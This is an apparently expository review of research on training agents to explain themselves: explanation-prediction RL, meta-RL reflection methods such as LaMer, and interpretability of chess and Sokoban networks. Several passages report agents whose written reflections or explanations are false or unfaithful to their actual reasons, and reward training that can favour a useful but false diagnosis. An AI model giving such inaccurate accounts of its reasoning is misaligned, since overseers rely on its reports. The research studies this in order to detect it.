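Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, used rewards to train agents in a simulated room with four objects. In a 2D version the objects vary in position, color, texture and shape, and in a 3D version size replaces shape. One object is unique in one respect, such as being the only green one, and the agent earns a reward for picking it up. The other features come in pairs, such as two pentagons and two triangles, so an agent that has looked at only three objects can't tell which one is odd.

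During training, the environment supplied two kinds of explanation. A property explanation, such as "This is a large, striped, purple pentagon," described the object in front of the agent. A reward explanation, such as "Correct, it is uniquely green," came after the agent's choice and gave the reason it was right or wrong.

The agent did not receive these sentences as input. It had to predict them. Its network has a memory and several output networks, or heads, that read the memory. One head chooses actions and another produces a sentence word by word. Training lowers a loss of roughly this form:

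$$L = L_{\text{reward}} + w \sum_k -\log p(x_k \mid x_1,\dots,x_{k-1}, m).$$

Here $L_{\text{reward}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss, $x_k$ is the $k$-th word of the sentence, $m$ is the memory's output, and $w$ is a weight between 0.03 and 0.2. Since both heads read the same memory, learning to predict the sentences also changes the information available for choosing actions. The agent needs no explanations after training.

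Lampinen and colleagues also built a meta-RL version, in which the agent has to experiment. In each four-trial episode, one feature (color, shape or texture) determines which object is rewarded, and the agent must find out which feature it is. In the first three trials no object is unique, but the agent can use a magic wand to change one feature of one object per trial. If it turns one of four identical objects pink, picks it up and gets a reward, then color is the relevant feature. In the fourth trial the wand does not work, and one object has a unique color, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. The right choice in this trial earns 10 points, compared with 1 in earlier trials.

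At the harder levels, two objects share each feature at the start. If two objects are green and two are purple, turning one green object purple makes the other green object unique, and the agent has to pick up that one.

| Task | Trained with explanations | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, 2D | 91.3% | 61.9% |
| Odd one out, 3D | 92.7% | 29.5% |
| Wand, easier levels | 96.9% | 24.0% |
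| Wand, harder levels | 90.5% | 24.6% |

Guessing would succeed about a quarter of the time, so agents without explanations learned nothing useful about the wand.

In the wand tasks, the reward explanations also named the feature that mattered. This is similar to training a belief network on the true answer for each training task, as Humplik and colleagues did, and to the extra prediction tasks that enabled the Alchemy agent to succeed. Suppose the agent has tried color without success, so that shape and texture are equally likely. If the explanation head gives "shape" probability $q$ and "texture" probability $1-q$, its expected loss is $-\tfrac12\log q - \tfrac12\log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = \tfrac12$. A well-trained head should therefore express the agent's belief state in ordinary words, without the translator that Kuo and colleagues needed. This follows from the loss function,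 but Lampinen and colleagues did not test it.

### What made the explanations useful

Having more to predict does not by itself explain the benefit. In 2D, the agents without explanations also had to reconstruct the image they saw, which contains far more information than a sentence, and they still did poorly. Separate exercises in finding, say, the red object did not help much either.

The content of the sentences mattered. Random sentences about objects that might not be in the room gave no benefit. Sentences that fitted the room but not the agent's latest action led to slow learning in the basic 2D task and no learning in the wand tasks. Giving the agent the explanations as input did not help, and it harmed learning when the agent also had to predict them, presumably because the agent could copy the sentence without working out the task.

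Without explanations, the 2D agents relied on the easiest features. They learned to use position, partly learned to use color, and hardly learned shape or texture at all. When only position and color could matter, they learned as fast as agents with explanations. (Most of these controls rest on two or three training runs each.)

In another experiment, one object during training was unique in color, shape and texture all at once, so an agent could succeed by attending to any of the three. In the test, one object had a unique color, another a unique shape, a third a unique texture, and a fourth had no unique feature. Agents trained without explanations chose by color 55% of the time, by shape 24% and by texture 15%. Agents trained with explanations that mentioned only color chose by color 96% of the time. With explanations about shape, agents chose by shape 88% of the time, and with explanations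 about texture, they chose by texture 86% of the time. The rewards were the same in every case, so the explanations alone determined how the agents generalized.

### Did the sentences explain the agent's choices?

Lampinen and colleagues scored the agents' choices and used the explanations only to measure how quickly the agents learned to predict them. They suggest that learning to explain might one day make an agent's behavior easier for people to interpret, but they did not test whether the agents' explanations did this.

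The sentences mostly describe the task. "Correct, it is uniquely green" explains why the environment gave a reward, and it would be equally true if the agent had picked the object by luck. The experiment with confounded features comes closest to testing whether the sentences explain the agent's choices, because agents trained on sentences about shape usually did choose by shape. But these agents had learned to explain rewards only in terms of shape, so they would presumably still have mentioned shape in the 12% of tests where they chose a different object.

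The network's design allows such mismatches because the action head does not take the sentence as input. Replacing a fully trained agent's explanation head with one that produces only false sentences would not change any of the agent's actions.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

Explanations can also help a learner that never acts during training. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, the learner imitates recordings of an expert. In each recording, the expert works with a causal graph of five variables, A to E. It first sets each variable in turn, then takes the action that most increases a named variable.

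In the training graphs, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test graphs, D was either the strongest influence on E or lay on the path from that influence to E. The agent could now act for itself, and it earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than did simple rules such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or following correlations.

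This is possible because the experiments follow much the same routine whatever the graph, so the agent can copy them. The results then contain the information the agent needs, and the skill of using such results can transfer to new graphs. However, the data were passive only in that the learner did not choose the actions, since they included the results of the expert's interventions.

Agents trained by imitation also learned the wand tasks, and learned them more easily if they had to predict explanations. When the features were confounded, the explanations again determined which feature the agents used.

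The final experiment used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. The researchers turned the wand task into text with three objects and put four complete example games in the prompt. Only two of the three features mattered in the examples, but the test game depended on the third. The model could work out the new feature if the examples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning. Without them, it had some success with the two familiar features but could not generalize to the third. The researchers used games with the familiar features to pick the best of ten prompts for each condition, so the result shows what a good prompt can achieve.

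After each experiment in the test game, Chinchilla wrote its own explanation, which became part of the text it used to make its next choice. Its explanations could therefore affect its actions, unlike the sentences from the earlier agents' explanation heads. But the researchers did not alter the explanations to see whether Chinchilla's final choice would change.

### Training across attempts

Reflexion, a method from 2023, is designed to use this kind of feedback. After a failed attempt, a language model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the reflection goes into its prompt for the next attempt. Reflexion does not train the model to do this well. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LaMer, which uses meta-RL to train this skill.

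A LaMer agent gets up to three attempts at the same puzzle, each from the same starting position. If it fails, it writes a reflection with a new plan. The next attempt begins with that reflection and a record of the earlier attempts. The agent adapts to a single puzzle through this text, which is the inner loop, while the outer loop changes the model's weights over many puzzles.

Let $g_t^{(n)}$ be the discounted reward from step $t$ to the end of attempt $n$, and let $N$ be the number of attempts, counted from 0. LaMer gives the action at that step a credit of

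$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}.$$

The second term credits an action for success in later attempts. Success earns 10 points, and $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is normally 0.6. If the agent fails twice and then succeeds, the actions in the first attempt receive 3.6 points and those in the second receive 6 (ignoring the discount within an attempt). Ordinary reinforcement learning treats attempts as independent and would give both failures zero, even if they had revealed where the mines were. LaMer also trains the reflection, using the reward from the next attempt.

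Jiang and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on three main tasks. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can get them stuck. In Minesweeper, it has to open every safe cell on a board with three hidden mines. In Webshop, a simulated online store, it has to buy a product that matches a description. GiGPO, the strongest ordinary reinforcement learning method they tested, trained on the same number of attempts. The table gives success rates on the first attempt and within three attempts.

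| Agent | Sokoban | Minesweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, untrained | 6.4%, then 12.1% | 5.5%, then 9.8% | 2.7%, then 3.5% |
| GiGPO | 41.6%, then 44.1% | 52.0%, then 55.1% | 73.4%, then 75.2% |
| LaMer | 42.4%, then 55.9% | 44.1%, then 74.4% | 67.8%, then 89.1% |

LaMer does worse than GiGPO on the first attempt at Minesweeper and Webshop, as expected of an agent that uses early attempts to gather information, but it then improves much more. The table's comparison is somewhat unfair because the GiGPO agent could not see its earlier attempts. When it could see past records and reflections, its success rate within three attempts rose to 47.9% on Sokoban and 60.4% on Minesweeper, and fell slightly to 74.0% on Webshop. LaMer still led by 8 to 15 points, but took about twice as long to train.

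LaMer also generalized better than ordinary reinforcement learning. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the researchers trained agents on four kinds of chore and tested them on two others. LaMer completed 81.0% of the tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. For tasks that involved moving two objects, the rates were 50.2% and 36.0%.

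To find out what the agent needs to remember, Jiang and colleagues trained versions with different memories. These are the success rates within three attempts:

| Carried over between attempts | Sokoban | Minesweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of moves and results | 34.8% | 69.5% | 89.3% |
| Reflections | 56.4% | 80.5% | 92.8% |
| Both | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

The version with only reflections did best on every task. This matters for explanation because that version could learn from a failed attempt only through text that a person can read.

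### Successors to LaMer

*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to games against opponents. The opponent keeps the same strategy throughout a trial, and the agent has to work it out. The reward for each game is the improvement over the game before. Apart from discounting, these rewards add up to the final game's score, so the agent can lose early games while it learns without lowering its total. At tic-tac-toe against a search program, MAGE succeeded in 67.2% of trials, compared with 60.2% for LaMer and 41.4% for GiGPO. It also reached the theoretical maximum of 65.6% in a simplified form of poker, but an untrained model reached 64.8%, so the poker result is weak evidence of learning.

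In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions using a search engine. At test time, the agent reflects on its search and tries again without being told whether its first answer was right. The researchers report relative gains of 9.2% to 19.3% over strong baselines.

Other systems separate the lesson from the agent that uses it. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) uses rewards to train one model to write instructions for another. The writer sees records of the other model's attempts, and its instructions must help with tasks that neither model has seen. The trained writer beat an untrained one on most new kinds of task. In *Meta-TTL* (2026), the outer loop revises a prompt that guides how an agent improves between attempts, so part of the learning rule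 is written in English.

However, meta-RL for language agents does not require written reflection. The agents in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) adapt from the complete transcript of their earlier attempts. They would be harder to explain, because the transcript does not show which events changed their strategy.

### When the text carries the adaptation

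A reflection can be one of the causes of what the agent does in its next attempt because it is part of that attempt's input, whereas an explanation written after a move can't have caused that move. Researchers can test whether a reflection affected the agent's behavior by editing it and replaying the attempt.

Even so, the agent may not use the reflection it wrote. It may instead learn from the record of its earlier attempts, if it has that too, or rely on the model's prior knowledge. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the agent writes a reflection recommending the center as the first move in tic-tac-toe, then cites this plan in its reasoning before playing there. But the center is a standard opening, so the model might have chosen it without the reflection.

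In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much stored experience affects what agents do. They studied four systems in which a language model with frozen weights receives records of past tasks, written lessons, or both. They removed this material, scrambled it, or replaced it with irrelevant text, and measured how performance changed.

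Damaging the records usually caused a large drop in success, while damaging the lessons often made almost no difference. In ReasoningBank, a system that stores only lessons, success fell when the researchers removed the lessons but hardly fell when they replaced them with strings of meaningless symbols. The lessons seemed to help for some reason other than their content. Larger models performed better overall but did not use the content much more. On some knowledge questions, records and lessons mattered about equally.

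These agents had no training in using their lessons, which were often vague and came from other tasks. A LaMer reflection is about the puzzle the agent is about to retry, and the outer loop rewards the agent for using it well. LaMer's agents might therefore be more sensitive to the content of their reflections, but the results don't settle this. A trial counts as a success if any of its three attempts succeeds, so trying different moves also raises the score, and LaMer's agents vary their moves more than GiGPO's. The comparison of memory types doesn't settle it either, because each version trained separately with its own type. A better test would give a trained agent a reflection about a different Minesweeper board. If the agent relies on its reflections, it should hit mines that its own reflection would have helped it avoid.

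Telling an agent to reflect does not always improve its results. In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026), a coding agent that sets up engineering simulations succeeded in 106 of 110 cases, with or without an instruction to reflect first. The instruction probably made no difference because the model already checks its work without being told to.

An agent can also follow a reflection that is false. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined old records of Reflexion with GPT-3.5 in ALFWorld. In 16 of the 50 tasks that required reflection, the agent kept writing nearly the same reflection. None of the 121 reflections from those 16 tasks mentioned the object the agent was supposed to find. One task was to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine. All 14 reflections for it were about a tomato and a microwave, although the correct instructions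 appeared at the start of every attempt.

The researchers then reran the 16 tasks, wiping the agent's memory before each attempt. The agent solved two of them on the first try, after previously needing seven and eight attempts, so its reflections had probably been hindering it. It still failed the other 14. GPT-4o mini, a later model, always named the right object but also solved only two of the tasks.

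People may want an explanation to give the agent's actual reasons and to be right about the task. In the tomato case, "I need to find the tomato" could be a faithful account of why the agent went looking for a tomato, even though it is wrong about the task. However, the reflection's account of why the last attempt failed is false.

Training by reward does not necessarily correct such errors, because it rewards reflections for being useful. Suppose a shopping agent buys shoes in the wrong size, then writes that the first pair was out of stock, so it should buy the second pair. If the second pair is the right size, the reflection earns full reward despite its false diagnosis. Similarly, one of the Minesweeper reflections that Jiang and colleagues print recommends opening a cell because it is not next to any open cell, then notes that it is next to an open cell marked 2. The agent could still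 follow the plan's list of cells despite this contradiction in its reasoning.

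## What have researchers found inside game-playing networks?

Researchers have identified human chess concepts and the moves a network is planning from the internal activity of game-playing networks. In several cases, altering that activity changed the network's moves. Each of these networks plays a single game, such as chess or the puzzle game Sokoban, and none is a meta-RL agent. But their strategies are the best studied of any learned by networks, so they show what researchers can discover about a strategy when they already understand the game.

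### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and its search explores possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in the network alone.

They treated a concept as any rule that turns a position into a number. Some concepts have yes-or-no answers, such as whether the player still has both bishops. Others are scores, such as king safety, which the researchers took from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. For each concept and each of the network's 20 layers, they trained a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games:

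$$\hat c = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{z} + b.$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the layer's activity, a list of 16,384 numbers, and $\hat c$ is the probe's estimate of the concept. A penalty pushes most of the weights $\mathbf{w}$ to zero, so the probe itself can compute little. The researchers tested the probes on 30,000 other positions and repeated the procedure for versions of the network saved during training. They also trained probes on the raw board and on an untrained network, to rule out concepts that a probe can easily read without the network having learned them.

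For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then improved quickly. In the trained network, accuracy usually rose over the first ten layers and then leveled off, but an opponent's threat of checkmate in one move became easier to read through all the layers. Stockfish's scores for threats and material (the value of the pieces on the board) became harder to read in the late layers of strong networks. The network may use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe misses. The 2021 preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* adds that some concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard to read at every layer.

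McGrath and colleagues also used the concepts to predict the network's own estimate of who would win. Material mattered first, while king safety and mobility began to matter much only at about 32,000 training steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author and former world champion, reached a similar view from games between saved versions of the network, before he saw the other results. He judged that the version at 16,000 steps had a crude grasp of material and that the main advance between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety.

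Separate training runs sometimes produced different preferences. In one well-known opening, Black has two replies that experts consider equally good. Two of four runs gave one of these replies a probability of about 90%, and the other two runs gave it less than 8%. An explanation of one network's choice may therefore be wrong for another network trained the same way.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

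Those probes could find only concepts that people had already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for new ones. They represented a concept as a vector $\mathbf{v}$ and found it by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a worse line. If $\mathbf{z}_t^+$ is the network's activity $t$ moves into the preferred line and $\mathbf{z}_t^-$ its activity at the same point in the worse one, the problem is

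$$\min \|\mathbf{v}\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{z}_t^+ \ge \mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{z}_t^- \ \text{ for every } t.$$

The condition requires the concept to be more strongly present throughout the preferred line, and the minimization keeps the vector simple. In practice the condition needs a margin, because a vector of zeros would satisfy it as written. To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two AlphaZero versions of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move.

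Most of the resulting vectors were useless or familiar, so two filters followed:

1. **Teachability.** The researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A second student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, for comparison. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.
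2. **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each vector from the main patterns of network activity in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

A concept that passes the second filter is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but people may already know something close to it. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The advanced pawn exposes Black's king, and a few moves later White can give up its queen for lesser pieces and have the better position. Without the pawn on h6, White would be losing. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but using it to prepare a long-term queen sacrifice is unusual.

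Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same three or four concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
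| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts once, this pattern of changes gives a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported.

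The paper describes no control group for the grandmasters, although it compares the student network with one that learned from random positions. The grandmasters may have improved partly because they had learned to expect strange-looking answers, a possibility that Schut and colleagues acknowledge, or because the second set of puzzles was easier. A control group that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions would help separate these effects. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

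Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were, and the researchers wrote the paper's descriptions themselves. The method can teach a skill without stating the reason for a move, and putting an engine's knowledge into words is a separate problem.

### Why a probe cannot show what caused a move

McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes show correlation, not causation. An invented network shows the difference. It contains two numbers, $a$ and $b$, which are both 1 when a knight sacrifice leads to checkmate and both 0 otherwise. The network plays the sacrifice ($m=1$) whenever $a$ is 1, and nothing depends on $b$. A probe can read the checkmate perfectly from $b$, yet

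$$p(m=1 \mid b=0) = 0, \qquad p(m=1 \mid \mathrm{do}(b=0)) = p(a=1).$$

In ordinary play, the network never sacrifices the knight when $b$ is 0. But if a researcher sets $b$ to 0, the network sacrifices exactly as often as before. Setting $a$ to 0 stops the sacrifices.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) generalizes this by writing a network as a chain of equations, $H_1=f_1(X)$, $H_2=f_2(H_1)$ and $Y=f_3(H_2)$, where $X$ is the input and $Y$ the output. Replacing the value of $H_1$ partway through a run is therefore an intervention on $H_1$, and the later equations carry its effect to the output. Because the network is deterministic, if the output changes while the input stays the same, the replacement must have caused the change.

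### Look-ahead in Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used such interventions on Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero. They studied the network that suggests moves, without the engine's search. This network had learned by imitating the search results of an earlier version, not directly from reward. It has 15 layers, and each layer has separate activations for each of the board's 64 squares.

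In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, information about the rook's move should affect its choice of the knight's move. The researchers tested this with activation patching, which copies activity from one run into another:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the correct first move.
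2. Make a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that spoils the correct move. Choose a change that strongly affects Leela but hardly affects a weaker network, so that it is likely to involve look-ahead.
3. Run Leela on the changed board and save its activity.
4. Run the original puzzle again, but at one layer replace the activity on one square with the saved activity for that square.
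5. Let the remaining layers run as usual and measure the fall in the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
6. Repeat for every square and layer.

At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The researchers compared this with the other squares, leaving out the first move's destination and the square they had changed on the board. The most influential of these 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would take 50% down to 37%.

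They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting this one connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the component's other 4,095 connections all at once had a much smaller effect.

Patching shows that the activity on h4 matters, but not what information it holds. To find that out, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe, which identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of Leela. Together, the two results support an explanation such as "it gives up the knight because the rook can then mate on h4" much better than either does alone.

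The puzzles were far from typical positions. The researchers started with 900,000 and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, but this depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override Leela's look-ahead. When that happens, a researcher could find the right continuation inside the network and still be wrong about why it played its move.

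### Plans in Sokoban agents

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent agent that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from reward. The agent is model-free, meaning nobody gave it a separate model of the game to plan with. Its memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers.

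The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Other probes predicted how the agent would next enter the square. Each probe used only the agent's memory at that square. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for the first five steps, as one would expect if the agent was still planning.

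To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. A probe has a weight vector $\mathbf{w}_k$ for each answer $k$, such as "right" or "never". The researchers added these vectors to the memory $\mathbf{g}$ at chosen squares:

$$\mathbf{g}'_{x,y} = \mathbf{g}_{x,y} + \mathbf{w}_k.$$

The researchers added the "never" vector along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar length.

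| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control matters because random vectors also made the agent take the long route in up to a third of cases, and their success varied widely between sets. Disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to change the agent's path. The probe vectors did much better in most comparisons, though their advantage was smallest for boxes in the first layer.

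In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) had already found a plan inside a similar agent and could use it to predict the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. This agent sometimes moves in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. Someone explaining its moves from the rules of Sokoban alone would think those steps were wasted.

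Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of how this kind of agent builds its plan. They could read the plan without probes because 59 of the memory's 96 channels directly mark the paths of the boxes and the agent. Each channel holds one number per square, so it can be drawn as a map of the board. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6%. Erasing it from the other 37 channels caused a drop of 10.5%. Erasing it from a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

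The network's weights extend each path one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase its last few steps, so that another path can replace it. As this account predicted, strengthening the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4 let the agent hold longer paths and solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

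The agent cannot report any of this. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out about similar work on the board game Othello, people use probes and interventions to study a network, but the network itself does not use them.

### Interventions in newer work

Researchers now also combine probes and interventions in other settings. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) applies the approach from the Leela and Sokoban studies to networks that solve routing problems.

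*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studies a language model that learned a board game through reinforcement learning. The researchers made 100 pairs of nearly identical boards with different best moves, then copied the model's activity from its run on one board into its run on the other. When they copied activity at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the first board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without copying and 12 when the activity came from an unrelated board. Copying at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect.

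The model's middle layers also contained a direction that represented whose turn it was. Shifting the activity along that direction did not change the move, but random shifts of the same size disrupted it. The model did not use this information to compute its move, like $b$ in the invented network. Someone who used only a probe might have included it in an explanation of the move.

Using only one type of intervention can also mislead, because the effect may come from incidental damage the intervention causes. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of hidden reasoning in a chess model, therefore applies six interventions of increasing severity to the same internal activity.

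### What would change for an agent that learns during a task

The Sokoban agent forms a new plan for each level but uses the same planning method every time. An RL² agent's memory also holds what it has learned about its task, and this changes its strategy. The research methods above could probably be adapted to such an agent, though the researchers did not try this in these studies.

The probes would need different labels. In chess, researchers can calculate the labels for a concept from the current board, but the slot machines have no board, so the labels would have to come from the history, such as the number of wins on the left machine. A probe that works after five pulls might fail after fifty if the network stores the same estimate differently as evidence builds up. With a MAML agent, whose weights change within a task, researchers might have to retrain the probe after every update.

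Activation patching would need pairs of histories instead of pairs of boards. Suppose a trial has six pulls, and the first five are all on the left machine and give win, loss, win, loss, win. The left machine's expected win rate is then 4/7 and the untried right machine's is 1/2, so the left machine is the best choice for the last pull. If the third result had been a loss, the left machine's expected win rate would be 3/7 and the right machine would be the best choice.

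Researchers would have to copy into the first history only the part of the second history's memory from which the probe reads the win rate. Copying the whole memory would make the agent act as if it had lived through the second history, whether or not it used the estimate, because an RL² agent's past affects its choices almost entirely through its memory. If the agent switched to the right machine after only that part was copied, that would be evidence that the estimate helped to produce its choice. As a control, researchers could copy the same part from a history with three wins in a different order. An agent that acts on the win rate alone should still choose the left machine.

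Activity copied from a real run is less likely than the translated beliefs that Mikulik and colleagues used to put the network in an unnatural state, but a mixture of two memories may still do so.

Explaining how the agent learns would require a longer test. In a trial with more pulls left, the researchers could make the same swap after the fifth pull and then let the left machine win twice. If the agent updates an estimate, a probe should then read 5/9, the estimate for four wins in seven pulls, rather than the 6/9 expected without the swap. A change in the next move could not show this updating, because an agent might use the copied number once and then ignore it when new results arrive.

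## Can a strong game-playing system explain its moves in words?

A chess system called QUEEN plays at about the level of a typical grandmaster and explains each move in fluent English. However, its descriptions of positions often contain errors, and nobody has tested whether the reasons it gives are the ones behind its moves. Another new method, BinProp, explains why an engine prefers one move to another and tests the explanation on further positions, but its explanations are not claims about how the engine chose. Neither method involves a meta-RL agent.

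### Strong engines and fluent language models

Chess engines such as Stockfish play far better than any person, but they output only a move, a number for how far ahead each side is, and a line of expected play, without reasons. Language models explain fluently but play less well and make false statements about the board. Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, split the models' chess commentary into small claims and checked them with chess software. They found that 22.0% of GPT-5.4's checkable claims were false without tools, and 9.2% were false when it could consult an engine and other chess tools. In a set of 265 moves, 41 were bad. Without tools, GPT-5.4 called 39 moves bad, but judging from its score, only about five of those were.

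Researchers have tried to combine strong play with explanations in words since 2018. The first systems learned from comments that players had posted on a chess forum, and later ones added an engine's evaluation. In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024) used concepts, such as king safety, that a linear classifier could detect in the activity of Leela Chess Zero. They measured how much each concept changed after a move and gave the most affected ones to GPT-4o, which wrote the comment. Five experienced players rated comments on 50 moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, correctness rose from 0.36 for GPT-4o alone to 0.60 for the combined system, close to the 0.62 for comments by people. However, this system explains moves it is given rather than moves it chose itself.

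### How QUEEN connects an engine to a language model

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, built QUEEN from two existing networks. One is a recent Leela network, which plays at a near-superhuman level without search and has 1,024 numbers per square at every layer. The other is SmolLM3, a general language model with three billion weights. New blocks between the language model's layers let it draw on Leela's activity as it writes, a technique called cross-attention. In simplified form, each block computes

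$$d' = d + \tanh(\alpha)\sum_{s=1}^{64} a_s\, V e_s .$$

Here $d$ is the language model's activity at the current word, $e_s$ is Leela's activity for square $s$, and $V$ is a trained matrix. The attention weights $a_s$ sum to one and depend on how well each square's activity matches $d$, so a sentence about the knight on f6 can draw mostly on f6. The trained number $\alpha$ starts at zero, so the blocks have no effect at first and gain influence gradually.

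A simpler design would pass the engine's output to the language model as text. *Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches in a similar system. One version received the engine's top moves and evaluations as text, and the other also received the engine's internal activity. The version with internal activity earned more reward on all six chess tasks throughout training. Harini and colleagues call the text-only version's shortfall "verbalization debt".

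### Learning to read the board

SmolLM3 cannot interpret Leela's activity without training. Bhaskar and colleagues trained the new blocks with questions of four kinds, in this order:

1. What is on the board now? For example, which pieces are on the g-file?
2. What can the pieces do now? For example, which of them can give check?
3. What will be on the board after a given sequence of one to eight moves?
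4. What could the pieces do then?

A program computed the correct answers, and both original networks stayed frozen. On new questions, accuracy was 99.97% for the first kind and 96.07% for the fourth.

QUEEN needed both the questions and Leela's activity to perform well. After initial training on written analyses, it found an acceptable first move in 73.9% of tactical puzzles, compared with 1.3% for a version that skipped the questions and 9.7% for one that received a list of the pieces instead of Leela's activity.

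### Merging analyses into an explanation

Those written analyses came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which analyzed 15,000 positions. The researchers kept the 8,602 analyses whose recommended move was legal and not a mistake, meaning that it cost less than 10 percentage points of expected win rate. Training on these taught the system the format: a discussion in prose, a best move and a line of expected play. Seven rounds of self-improvement followed:

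1. The current version analyzes a position and names three promising moves. If all three are mistakes, Stockfish's best move replaces the worst of them.
2. It analyzes the three positions that those moves lead to, from the opponent's side.
3. If one of these analyses recommends a mistake, the process starts again from that position. This finds positions that the system misjudges although it can handle the ones that follow.
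4. A program picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three analyses into an explanation of the original position, with instructions to add nothing of its own.
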